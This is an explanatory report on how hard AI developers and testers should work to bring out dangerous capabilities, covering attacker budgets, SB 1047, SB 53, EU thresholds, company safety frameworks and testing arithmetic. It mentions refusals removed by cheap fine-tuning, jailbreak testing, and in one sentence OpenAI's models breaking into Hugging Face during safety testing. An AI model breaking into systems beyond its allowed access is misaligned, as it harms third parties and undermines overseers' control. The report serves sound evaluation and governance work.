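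A model fine-tuned below that line counted as a derivative of the original. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Its safety plan also had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of changes made after training. In effect, the bill set an attacker budget that developers had to plan for.

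That budget of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost more than $10 million. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the work would take about 21 million chip-hours, or roughly $42 million to $94 million at $2 to $4.50 an hour. OpenAI's attacker, with a seven-figure budget, would have stayed well below that threshold, so the original developer would have been responsible for the result. But gpt-oss itself was too small for the bill to cover, since training it took about 3 × 10^24 operations on the same assumptions.

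Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The low cost of fine-tuning supports his objection, since an attacker can specialise a small model for very little money. It also supports the bill's derivative rule, which would have made developers consider cheap modifications to the models the bill covered.

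California's later law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It adds the computing used in any later fine-tuning to that used in the original training run.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model legally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, and the EU classes the model as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. That would cost about $5 million to $10 million on the assumptions above, near the top of OpenAI's attacker budget.

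A criminal who fine-tunes a model won't register as its provider, so these thresholds mainly divide responsibility among law-abiding companies. They are also a poor guide to whether a model will still refuse harmful requests. Dombrowski and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals in no more than 24 training steps, a tiny fraction of any of the thresholds.

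## What company frameworks and official guidance require

Legal thresholds determine who is responsible for a modified model, but companies mostly decide for themselves how hard to test their own models. They describe their approach in safety frameworks, which are published policies on what dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Some promise to test about as hard as an attacker would, but they rarely specify an amount of money, computing or time.

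Governments now rely on these frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the legal meaning of a violation under SB 53 is still unclear. A regulator could check a promise to spend $1 million on elicitation much more easily than a promise to match "realistic attackers", so the threat of fines may encourage vague wording.

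### How companies score on matching attackers

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, first published their assessment in December 2025. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

One criterion is whether a company has shown that its testing can "match the elicitation efforts of potential threat actors". For full marks, the company must explain why its methods will bring out at least as much capability as the relevant attackers could with their resources. For example, it might test a version of the model that never refuses, or one fine-tuned for the dangerous task, in case attackers get the weights. It must also report details such as how much compute it used for fine-tuning.

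| Company | Framework rated | Score | Wording on elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | 90% | Tests approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract" |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | 75% | Testers have "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | 75% | Resources should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in its threat models |
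| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | 50% | "We seek to equip the model" to bring out its abilities |
| Amazon | Frontier model framework (2025) | 25% | "Maximal capability evaluations" find the "outer bounds" of the model's abilities |

Meta, whose framework dates from February 2025, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, also scored 50%. The other five companies, including xAI, Naver and Cohere, scored zero.

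No company earned full marks. The top three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, all lost points for not stating how much computing they use for fine-tuning. The raters also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to explain which elicitation methods they expect from different attackers, and Microsoft to state what resources it assumes its attackers have. OpenAI scored 90% because it adopts the criterion "almost word for word" and lists suitable methods. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. OpenAI's score therefore means that it has promised nearly the right thing, which is much weaker evidence than a test shown to match an attacker.

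The raters gave Amazon a low score, objecting that it doesn't describe how it finds the outer bounds of a model's abilities or why its method is thorough enough. A test that found those bounds would outdo every attacker. But as Barnett and Thiergart argued, no test can show that elicitation was as good as possible, so Amazon has promised something it can't show it has done.

A detailed account of the attacker doesn't guarantee a good score either. xAI scored zero on matching its elicitation to attackers, although the raters count its published threat model for biological and chemical weapons among the most detailed of the twelve. xAI divides an attack into four stages at which someone could intervene, and names SecureBio and RAND among the outside bodies that helped develop the threat model. Cohere also scored zero, because it has chosen not to assess risks from such weapons.

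One of two criteria related to how long a test result stays valid is how often a company repeats its tests. Anthropic scored 100% under its old policy, which required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months of improvements to elicitation. Microsoft scored 75% for retesting at least every six months, and OpenAI scored zero because it set no schedule. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an attacker's budget buys about 3.6 times as much after six months, so even on Microsoft's schedule a result can be well out of date before the next test.

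The other criterion is whether a company leaves a margin for improvements made after the test. The raters note that reasoning models need a larger margin because users can often improve results by using more computing power on each answer. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on this criterion, at 50%.

### Matching an attacker or extrapolating to one

OpenAI's wording calls for testers to do about as much as the attacker would. Anthropic's old policy and Microsoft's framework let testers spend less than the attacker and estimate what the attacker's extra spending would add.

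Suppose a tester can afford $100 per task and assumes an attacker with $10,000. If the model's success rate is 20% at $100 and has been rising by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget, two more increases would take it to 40%. The tester can make this estimate without paying for the expensive runs. The method fails on tasks that a model solves only with a large budget, such as those in AISI's suite that needed more than 10 million tokens, because a tester who stopped earlier would see no successes to extrapolate from.

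Microsoft lets its testers choose their methods. It lists techniques they might use, including fine-tuning, several copies of the model working together, better prompts, and whichever tools work best. It does not specify how far testers may extrapolate beyond the budget they measured. A tester could satisfy the rule by measuring up to half of the attacker's budget or a thousandth of it, though only the first would be good evidence.

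OpenAI also ties elicitation to the kind of access it expects attackers to have. Its testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, and they add fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. This fits an attacker who uses a closed model through OpenAI's service, but not one who steals the weights and fine-tunes them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, faults the framework for not discussing the details of its capability tests. That criticism is fairer about amounts than about methods, which OpenAI does name. The elicitation passage that the raters quote gives no number of tokens or attempts and no sum of money.

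### Anthropic's number and how it disappeared

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required the company to set aside 1% of computing for elicitation and keep a sixfold safety margin between its tests and the danger level. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced these figures with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date as research advances.

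Another weakness of the old rule, assuming that it meant 1% of the computing used in training, was that the test budget depended on the model's training compute, while an attacker's money does not. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, 1% would come to about 700,000 hours on an H100 chip, or $1.4 million to $3.1 million at $2 to $4.50 an hour. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, 1% would have been about 21,000 hours and cost less than $100,000, a tenth or less of the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for someone attacking that model. The 2024 wording fixed this by tying the effort to the attacker, but it dropped the one figure that an outsider could have checked.

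Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and contains no rule on elicitation effort. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the company's main reason for the rewrite as a collective action problem. If Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place while its competitors didn't, less careful developers could take the lead. This argument is about pauses and safeguards, and gives no reason to drop a rule about how hard to test.

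Anthropic comes closer to giving a reason when it says it can't yet provide "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe and leaves the form of the evidence open. It acknowledges a drawback, which is that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. The 75% score in the rating is for version 2.2 of the policy, and the current version would probably score lower on the same criterion. Anthropic covers legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, so those could include a rule on elicitation.

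The new policy describes attackers and gives a budget for one type. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic worries about individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more, it worries about a "well-resourced team". A footnote gives the example of a programme with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from top universities. That budget is above the limit for RAND's criminal syndicate category (OC3, up to $1 million) and fits its category for state-sponsored groups (OC4, up to $10 million).

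The footnote helps define what a model would have to make possible before Anthropic considered it dangerous, but Anthropic doesn't use the figure to decide how much its testers should spend. The policy also sets no capability threshold for hacking, the field where other organisations have published the most about the cost of an attack.

Anthropic wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. This target doesn't depend on guessing an attacker's budget, and Anthropic can check it against what motivated outsiders have managed. But it measures the strength of the company's safeguards, and Anthropic has set no similar target for tests of what a model can do without them.

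Readers may get more detail from the Risk Reports that Anthropic now promises every three to six months. Each report must describe the company's threat models and its evidence, including test results, on what its AI models can do. Anthropic may remove sensitive details from the public version but must disclose that it has done so.

Outside reviewers who see the fuller version of a report must judge whether it has enough information to assess the risks, and they could ask which attacker a test represents. Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can request a review in other cases. A model that helped with weapons but couldn't automate research might therefore go without a review.

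### OpenAI's safety margin

OpenAI has two frameworks. It announced the second version of its Preparedness Framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and was still applying it in August 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It serves as both OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework OpenAI must maintain under the EU code. OpenAI lists the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, among its influences. NIST released that guidance in January 2023, before AI companies began publishing safety frameworks.

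OpenAI puts less weight on the attacker in the public summary of its document for regulators than in its Preparedness Framework. It says that scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, so it treats the result of a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". The summary's section on risk assessment has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's promise to approximate what the assumed adversary could extract. The full document that the AI Office receives may be more specific.

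OpenAI relies instead on safety margins. If its tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company may treat the model as having crossed it. This happened with GPT-6 Astra before the September finding that the model had reached the "Critical" level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in the model, based on its latest internal tests and expert assessments.

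A margin of this kind protects against an attacker who does better than the testers, even if nobody knows the attacker's budget. How well it works depends on its size, which OpenAI describes only as "appropriate". It does not help when testers overestimate what a weak attacker could do.

OpenAI defines a severe risk as one in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The same document describes attackers only in words. In biology and chemistry, they are "novice actors" with a basic technical background at one level and experts at the next. In hacking, they are "small organizations" whose operations the model would help to scale up, and at the highest level the model needs only a goal from its user.

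### Attackers without a budget

Most of these descriptions cover a wide range of budgets. The table matches some of them to levels on RAND's scale and shows how many AISI runs each budget would buy, at about $10 for a run capped at 50 million tokens. The matches are rough judgements, and the run counts hold only if the whole budget goes on computing.

| Description | Where it appears | Plausible budget | Runs it would buy |
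|---|---|---|---|
| "Moderately skilled actor" | Amazon's threshold for hacking | $1,000 to $10,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| "Small organizations" | OpenAI's middle tier for hacking | $10,000 to $1 million | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| "Moderately resourced group" | A footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2 | $10,000 to $1 million | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| "Realistic attackers" | Anthropic's version 2.2 | $1,000 to $10 million | 100 to 1 million |

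Amazon's phrase is the narrowest because it includes an example, someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, but it doesn't specify how long that person would keep trying. In a footnote, Anthropic excluded techniques that need large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. This gives some indication of the group's skill and equipment, but not of how many attempts it could make.

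The broadest phrase, "realistic attackers", could describe a hobbyist or a state-sponsored group, whose budgets on RAND's scale differ by a factor of 10,000. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who can afford 100 runs has about a 10% chance of success, while one who can afford 10,000 is almost certain to succeed. Testing with either budget would be consistent with a company's promise to match a realistic attacker.

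The wording of Google DeepMind's framework has become vaguer. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 and found that the company had replaced two hacking thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, with a single shared definition. For weapons, the framework now refers to the help a model gives in "reference scenarios", and a reader would need to see those scenarios to know who the attacker is. Stelling and colleagues add that the company may have had good reasons for the changes but published no explanation.

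### What test reports disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss followed its Preparedness Framework only in part. The company fine-tuned the model before releasing it, as the framework required, and also specified an attacker's budget, which the framework didn't require. But the researchers used basic scaffolds, although the framework called for the best available ones. The tests therefore matched an attacker's access more fully than an attacker's skill.

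Reports from 2026 usually include some of the test settings. The table lists settings from five of these reports, and its last column is an inference about which attacker those settings fit.

| Report | Settings stated | Attacker the settings fit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Ten attempts at each Cybench puzzle, scored as the average success rate | Someone who gets one try |
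| AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each | Someone who can pay for long runs against an undefended network |
| AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 (July) | Ten attempts at The Last Ones, with no reported fine-tuning | Someone who uses the model as its developer supplies it |
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (September) | Five attempts at each ExploitBench flaw, any one of which can earn full credit | Someone who can fail four times without consequences |
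| AISI's report on Zero Energy (December) | Number of runs, median cost and time, no internet access, safeguards off | Someone with a few hundred dollars who has already got past the safeguards |

Each row describes a different attacker, so readers can't compare the success rates directly. The number of attempts is the easiest setting to find. McFadyen and colleagues checked published benchmark scores and found that token limits are less common across the field. No setting in the table measures the staff time spent on a scaffold.

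The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives an "attacker budget" for its jailbreak tests, but this budget counts attempts, not money. An attacker with ten accounts could therefore have the same budget as one with a thousand, although the provider would find the second much harder to shut out.

Companies' risk ratings can also hide large differences in cost between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI treats all three as "High" in both hacking and biological and chemical risk, although an attacker can buy much more use of Luna for the same money. If Luna can do the same harmful tasks as Sol, people with smaller budgets can now do them too, which the shared rating doesn't show.

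Irregular disclosed more by publishing success rates and costs for its two difficult hacking challenges. Readers can use those numbers to estimate what a given budget would buy, so Irregular didn't need to choose one attacker for them. Companies could publish the same numbers for their own tests without revealing how to carry out an attack.

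## How much effort a tester should spend

Readers who know a test's costs and success rates can work out what an attacker with a given budget could achieve, up to the largest budget tested. Testers have four main ways to set that limit. They can spend about as much as the likely attacker would, spend more than that, keep spending until the score stops rising, or measure at a wide range of budgets and publish the whole curve.

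### Matching the likely attacker

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes the aim of elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing as a motivated attacker would use. A score matched to the attacker's resources is the easiest to act on, because it reflects what the people the developer is worried about could do. If the developer is worried about novices, a test limited to a novice's resources won't raise the alarm over something only specialists could do.

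To match an attacker, a tester has to know both the attacker's budget and how many such attackers there are. Suppose a success costs $10,000 on average and an amateur has $1,000. A tester who spends $1,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing a success, the same as the amateur. But if twenty amateurs each spend $1,000 on the same problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, and a tester who spends only $1,000 will still probably report that the model failed.

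### Spending more than the attacker

Barnett and Thiergart's case for misuse testing depends on testers doing better than attackers, since otherwise attackers could succeed where testers failed. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives the example of a developer that hires 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse its model. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try, and each is probably more skilled. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too, so they stay ahead of attackers.

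Redwood compares labour and skill, but time matters too. A hundred contractors working for a month put in 100 person-months, while thirty terrorists working for a year put in 360. Redwood also accepts that no team can stand in for everyone who works on open models. The policy is weakest against states, whose abilities are classified. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

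Shah and colleagues tentatively reject the policy of putting in more "quality-weighted" effort than the attacker, where an expert's hour counts for more than a beginner's. They describe it as "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". They point out that there is always some further way to raise a model's score, so the work has no natural end, and they call the right amount of effort an open question. METR similarly designed its 2024 protocol to avoid being overly conservative.

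The cost of testing has risen since then. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers face rapidly rising computing costs, and some say they get far less time with models before release. Longer tests also carry risks. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A tester can outdo an attacker with less effort by using an advantage the attacker won't have. Shah and colleagues suggest this for teams that attack a model's safeguards, for example by giving them full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack. In a hacking test, the tester could tell the model which part of a program contains the flaw. If the model still can't write an exploit, an attacker without the hint would probably need many more attempts. If it succeeds, though, the tester has learned only that the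 model can exploit the flaw when told where to look.

Critics of high-effort testing also argue that attackers seldom use all the resources they could. Barnett and Thiergart concede that a state may prefer its own staff to a mediocre model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer some evidence from phishing. Language models write fluent scam emails at almost no cost, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. Having to write the emails probably never held scammers back. Some may even want their emails to look suspicious, so that only the most gullible people reply.

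That evidence comes from a time when models could do little more than write text. The objection also weakens as successes get cheaper, since an attacker needs to invest very little if a break-in costs $168, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Where success is still expensive, a tester could reasonably assume that most attackers will give up early. But there is much less evidence about attackers' habits than about what models can do, so it would be better to test with the budget attackers could spend and state any discount for giving up early separately.

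### Spending until the score stops rising

In the Princeton-led study of hacking agents, Wei and colleagues recommend that testers, at a minimum, keep raising the number of attempts and the number of turns per attempt until the score levels off, and show that it has. Testers can follow this rule without guessing anything about the attacker.

The rule works on easy tasks. On InterCode, a set of high-school hacking puzzles, Seah and colleagues found that two models achieved almost all their successes within 2.5 million tokens, and one had solved more than half of the puzzles by 125,000. Doubling the cap to 5 million added almost nothing, so the testers could reasonably stop there.

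Harder hacking tasks may have no saturation point that a tester can reach. On AISI's simulated networks, performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, and AISI saw no plateau. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 30% of the time at 50 million tokens and gains about 5.4 percentage points with each doubling. If that pace held, the success rate would be above 50% at 800 million tokens and still rising. A failed run of that length would cost about $160 at $0.20 per million tokens.

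A flat curve can also mislead. Wei and colleagues' own agent gained less and less from extra turns, partly because it often got stuck repeating itself, which a better scaffold might have prevented. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the weak gains from extra tokens in their study reflect their set-up and don't rule out larger gains with other tools. Progress on long tasks can also come in steps. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tracked the best score that AI research agents had reached at each point in their runs and found long flat stretches between gains. A tester who stops during one of those stretches may report a limit that the agent would have passed if the run had continued.

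The "minimum informative budgets" that AISI plans follow a weaker version of the same rule. A budget is large enough once a model has stopped solving new tasks, even if more tokens would help it solve the old ones more reliably. These budgets will need updating for each generation of models. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the latest models score even higher with 100 million tokens or more, at least twice the earlier cap.

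### Publishing the whole curve

AISI currently advises reporting capability as a curve over many budgets, so that readers can find the budget that matches the attacker they care about. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high end shows what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and the low end shows what is within reach of everyone else. A curve also lets readers distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that ran out of tokens, which a single low score doesn't.

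A curve of results against budget costs no more than one set of runs at its highest budget, but it doesn't show what would happen above that budget. *Beyond Success Rate* gives an example in which the researchers had capped DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs on Cybench at a low limit. The model seemed to gain almost nothing from a higher budget, but the records couldn't show what it would have done above the cap.

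AISI's curves also show only how success rises with tokens per attempt. An attacker can make more attempts, improve the scaffold or fine-tune the model as well. Even with a published curve, somebody has to choose which token budget matters when deciding whether to release a model, and a developer in a hurry might prefer a low one.

### Five attempts against a thousand

Suppose a tester has a set of 71 hacking tasks, the size of AISI's suite, and each run costs $10. Five attempts at each task come to 355 runs and $3,550, or $50 a task. An attacker with $10,000 cares about only one of the 71 and puts all the money into it, which buys 1,000 attempts. If each attempt at that task succeeds 0.5% of the time, then

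chance that the tester sees no success = 0.995^5 = 97.5%

chance that the attacker succeeds = 1 − 0.995^1,000 = 99.3%

The attacker has less than three times the tester's total budget but spends 200 times as much on the task it chooses. The tester has to cover every task an attacker might choose, so a tester with the same total budget would still spend far less on each one. Matching the attacker's spending on all 71 tasks would cost $710,000.

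Testers do learn something by spreading attempts over many tasks. If all 71 tasks had a 0.5% success rate, the tester would have an 83% chance of seeing at least one success among the 355 runs. But the model would score only around 0.5%, which looks like failure, although $10,000 would almost certainly be enough to solve any task in the set. A tester might even dismiss an occasional success as a fluke. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five attempts solve it. A task with a 0.5% success rate would pass that test in about one of every 4,000 sets of five attempts.

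Five failures are also very weak evidence that a task is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur writes about tests that try to provoke harmful answers, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the success rate is 0.5% or half that. For n failures in a row, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

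(0.995 ÷ 0.9975)^n

After five failures, the odds have fallen by about 1%. Halving them takes 277 failures, which cost $2,770, and cutting them to a tenth takes 918.

Kaur proposes using a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply, rather than a larger test. In this example, if the tester's staff found a scaffold that raised the success rate from 0.5% to 10%, five attempts would have a 41% chance of producing at least one success. Money spent on tools can therefore be worth far more than the same money spent on repeated attempts, though the work takes skilled people.

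The attacker's 99.3% chance of success depends on three assumptions: attempts are independent, the attacker has a checker that detects when one has worked, and the attacker can reset the target after each failure. The table shows how much each assumption matters.

| Situation | Tester sees a success | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 2.5% | 99.3% |
| Defenders notice one failure in 100 and shut the attacker out | 2.5% | 33% |
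| The target can't be reset, so the attacker gets one attempt | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| The attacker can't recognise a success and picks one result at random | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| The 0.5% is an average: one target in 20 has a 10% success rate and the rest are impossible | 2% | 5% |

In the last row, repeated failures suggest that the target is one of the impossible ones, so the attempts are no longer independent from the attacker's point of view. The attacker also doesn't know which row applies. Spending $10,000 on a target that has already resisted 300 attempts takes confidence that a later attempt will succeed, so many attackers would probably stop sooner.

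The example assumes that each attempt uses 50 million tokens. The attacker's $10,000 buys 50 billion tokens, which could instead be split into ten attempts of 5 billion each. By AISI's rule of thumb, a model needs billions of tokens to do a week of skilled human work. If the target requires that much work, the tester's five attempts would fail, as would a thousand more of the same length, but the ten longer attempts might succeed.

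### Choosing and pricing the attacker

The four policies are easier to combine than to choose between. A tester can take the attacker from the first and the curve from the last, and proceed in six steps:

1. Name the threat actor.
2. Set the actor's budget and decide how they would concentrate it.
3. Convert the budget into tokens, attempts, staff time and training.
4. Run as much of that as the tester can afford.
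5. Extrapolate the rest.
6. Add a margin for cheaper computing and better methods.

For the first step, Zhang proposes a profile that describes an actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has its own tiers, so a tester can describe someone with little money and a lot of skill, who is hard to place on RAND's scale. Zhang wants developers to write the profile down before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise a developer who dislikes the result can decide afterwards that the attacker was poorer than first assumed.

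A description of the attacker may not be specific enough to set a test budget. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy, no expertise in the subject, no laboratory, and repeated access to a commercial model. This is clear by the field's standards, but "repeated" could mean ten questions or ten thousand.

RAND's professional working alone has several weeks and up to $10,000. Suppose this attacker wants a way into one widely used program that they can install on their own machine. The main decision in the second step is whether to put all the money into that program or spread it over many. Concentrating the money is the dangerous case here. An attacker willing to rob anybody would spread it, so the average over all tasks is more informative about that attacker. The second step can overestimate the computing budget because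 RAND's figure covers the whole operation, including anything else the attacker must buy. It can underestimate the budget if the attacker uses a stolen account and pays nothing.

The third step turns $10,000 into 50 billion tokens. The best way to divide them among attempts depends on the task and the model. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long on their five public benchmarks. Ten short attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. On TerminalBench, splitting helped only when the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting, and a few did worse. A tester who spends the whole budget on short attempts may therefore underestimate an attacker who divides the same budget better.

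Time is less of a constraint because attempts can run in parallel. If each attempt took ten hours, the professional could finish 1,000 of them in six weeks by running ten at once. They would work about 240 hours in that time, and the tester's staff should put a comparable amount of skilled work into the scaffold. Fine-tuning would come out of the same $10,000, which would rent an H100 chip for about 2,200 hours if none of it went to attempts. Fine-tuning would also help only if the attacker had the model's weights.

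Trial runs can improve the cost estimate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) predicted what an agent would spend on a coding task from its spending on four others, and the predictions were typically off by 161%. One trial run on the new task, which cost 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten runs cut it to 25%. However, a tester learns almost nothing from a trial run about whether a thousand attempts would succeed.

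### Cheap tests first

A tester with $25,000 can't spend as much on every task as the professional would spend on one. It makes sense to start with cheap tests and spend the rest where the answer is still in doubt. The AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, described a similar sequence in its own work, in which its experts used automated tests to find where to look more closely.

A test with a small token budget is conclusive only if the model passes. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite at the low cap of 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could hardly have changed the result. If a model fails, testers have to retest it with a larger budget.

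Researchers are trying to make the first round even cheaper. *PACE* (2026) explores whether a small set of ordinary questions, which cost far less to run, can predict how well a model will do as an agent. This could help a tester decide which models to test fully. It is less likely to show how a model behaves after 50 million tokens, when recovering from its own mistakes matters more than what it knows.

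*EarlyEval* (2026) describes a way to save money within each run. One pass over a long software benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model the researchers looked at. They trained a program to predict from a run's early steps whether it would succeed, so that the tester could stop the run early. On three benchmarks this saved many tokens and left the models' scores and rankings about the same. The method is risky in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a program that has learned what most successful runs look like may cut off the unusual run that would have succeeded late, which is the kind the tester is trying to find.

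Suppose the first round costs $3,550 and leaves 20 of the 71 tasks unsolved. With another $20,000, the tester can make 100 attempts at each of the 20. If all 100 attempts at a task fail, the model's success rate on it is probably below 3%. But the professional attacker, with 1,000 attempts, needs a success rate of only 0.3% to have a 95% chance of solving the task at least once. The tester could instead spend the $20,000 on 1,000 attempts at each of two tasks, matching the attacker there, but would then learn nothing more about the other 18.

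A middle course is to spend more on the tasks where the model still seems to be making progress. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* tested whether language models could forecast the rest of a research agent's progress curve. From the first 5–20% of a single run, no forecaster did better than assuming that the score would stay where it was. Given several runs at each task, the models could rank the tasks by how much room for improvement was left. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for this ranking rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. Research tasks show partial progress, however, and a hacking task that shows none until the agent finds the flag would give forecasters much less information.

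### Extrapolating to the attacker's budget

The tester now has to estimate what happens between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues' method, which fits a distribution of success rates, suits this step when many tasks have at least a few successes. If every attempt has failed, there is little information for fitting the distribution.

Failed attempts are more informative if the tester divides the task into stages, which is why Shah and colleagues recommend milestones. Suppose an attack has four stages, and about one attempt in five gets through each stage it reaches. Out of 100 attempts, about 20 would pass the first stage, four the second and one the third. Most likely none would finish, and a pass-or-fail score would then show only zero out of 100. Multiplying the four rates gives a success rate of 0.16%, which would give the professional about an 80% chance of succeeding at least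 once in 1,000 attempts.

The estimate is weakest at the last stage. Only one attempt reached it, so the tester has no real evidence that its success rate is also one in five. The attacker's chance is zero if that stage needs something the model can't do at all, and higher than the estimate if the stage is easy. The tester could measure that rate directly by giving the model a hint that lets it start at the last stage.

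AISI says it is developing methods to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs, and lists whether this can work at all as an open question. Until someone answers it, a tester can check the method by running a few tasks at the full budget and comparing the results with the forecasts. If the forecasts are too low on those tasks, they are probably too low on the rest.

### Margins in compute and in months

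Prices fall while the tester works, so the attacker can afford more attempts by the time the tester has finished. At Epoch AI's average rate of price decline, the professional's $10,000 would pay for about 3,600 attempts after six months and 13,000 after a year. With 3,600 attempts, a success rate of 0.08% per attempt gives a 95% chance of at least one success. The tester's 100 failures ruled out only rates above 3%, so the tester has to extrapolate across a gap of more than thirtyfold after six months, up from tenfold.

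Developers usually express margins in other units. Shah and colleagues describe margins in months and in multiples of "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra computing. The developer picks a test score that shows the model is still that far from the danger threshold. Anthropic's earlier policies used a sixfold increase in computing as the margin, and later a fourfold increase as the point for retesting. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in computing and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Numbers like these have become rarer, though Microsoft still promises to retest at least every six months.

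These buffers give a developer time to prepare safeguards before its next model becomes dangerous, but they offer less protection against an attacker who gets more out of the present one. If a good elicitation technique improves a model as much as five to twenty times the training compute would, as the research AISI cites suggests, it could use up a fourfold or sixfold buffer at once, with no change to the model. But that estimate is old, and METR's later comparison of scaffolds found no gain. A tester therefore has very little evidence for choosing a margin for better methods, which could reasonably be anything from nothing to twentyfold.

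Barnett and Thiergart doubt that buffers work even for their intended purpose. A buffer depends on a model showing some weaker, related ability well before the dangerous one, and on testers checking for it in time. The dangerous ability could follow the weaker one before the next test. The two could also appear together if they have a common cause, such as a new elicitation method that improves both.

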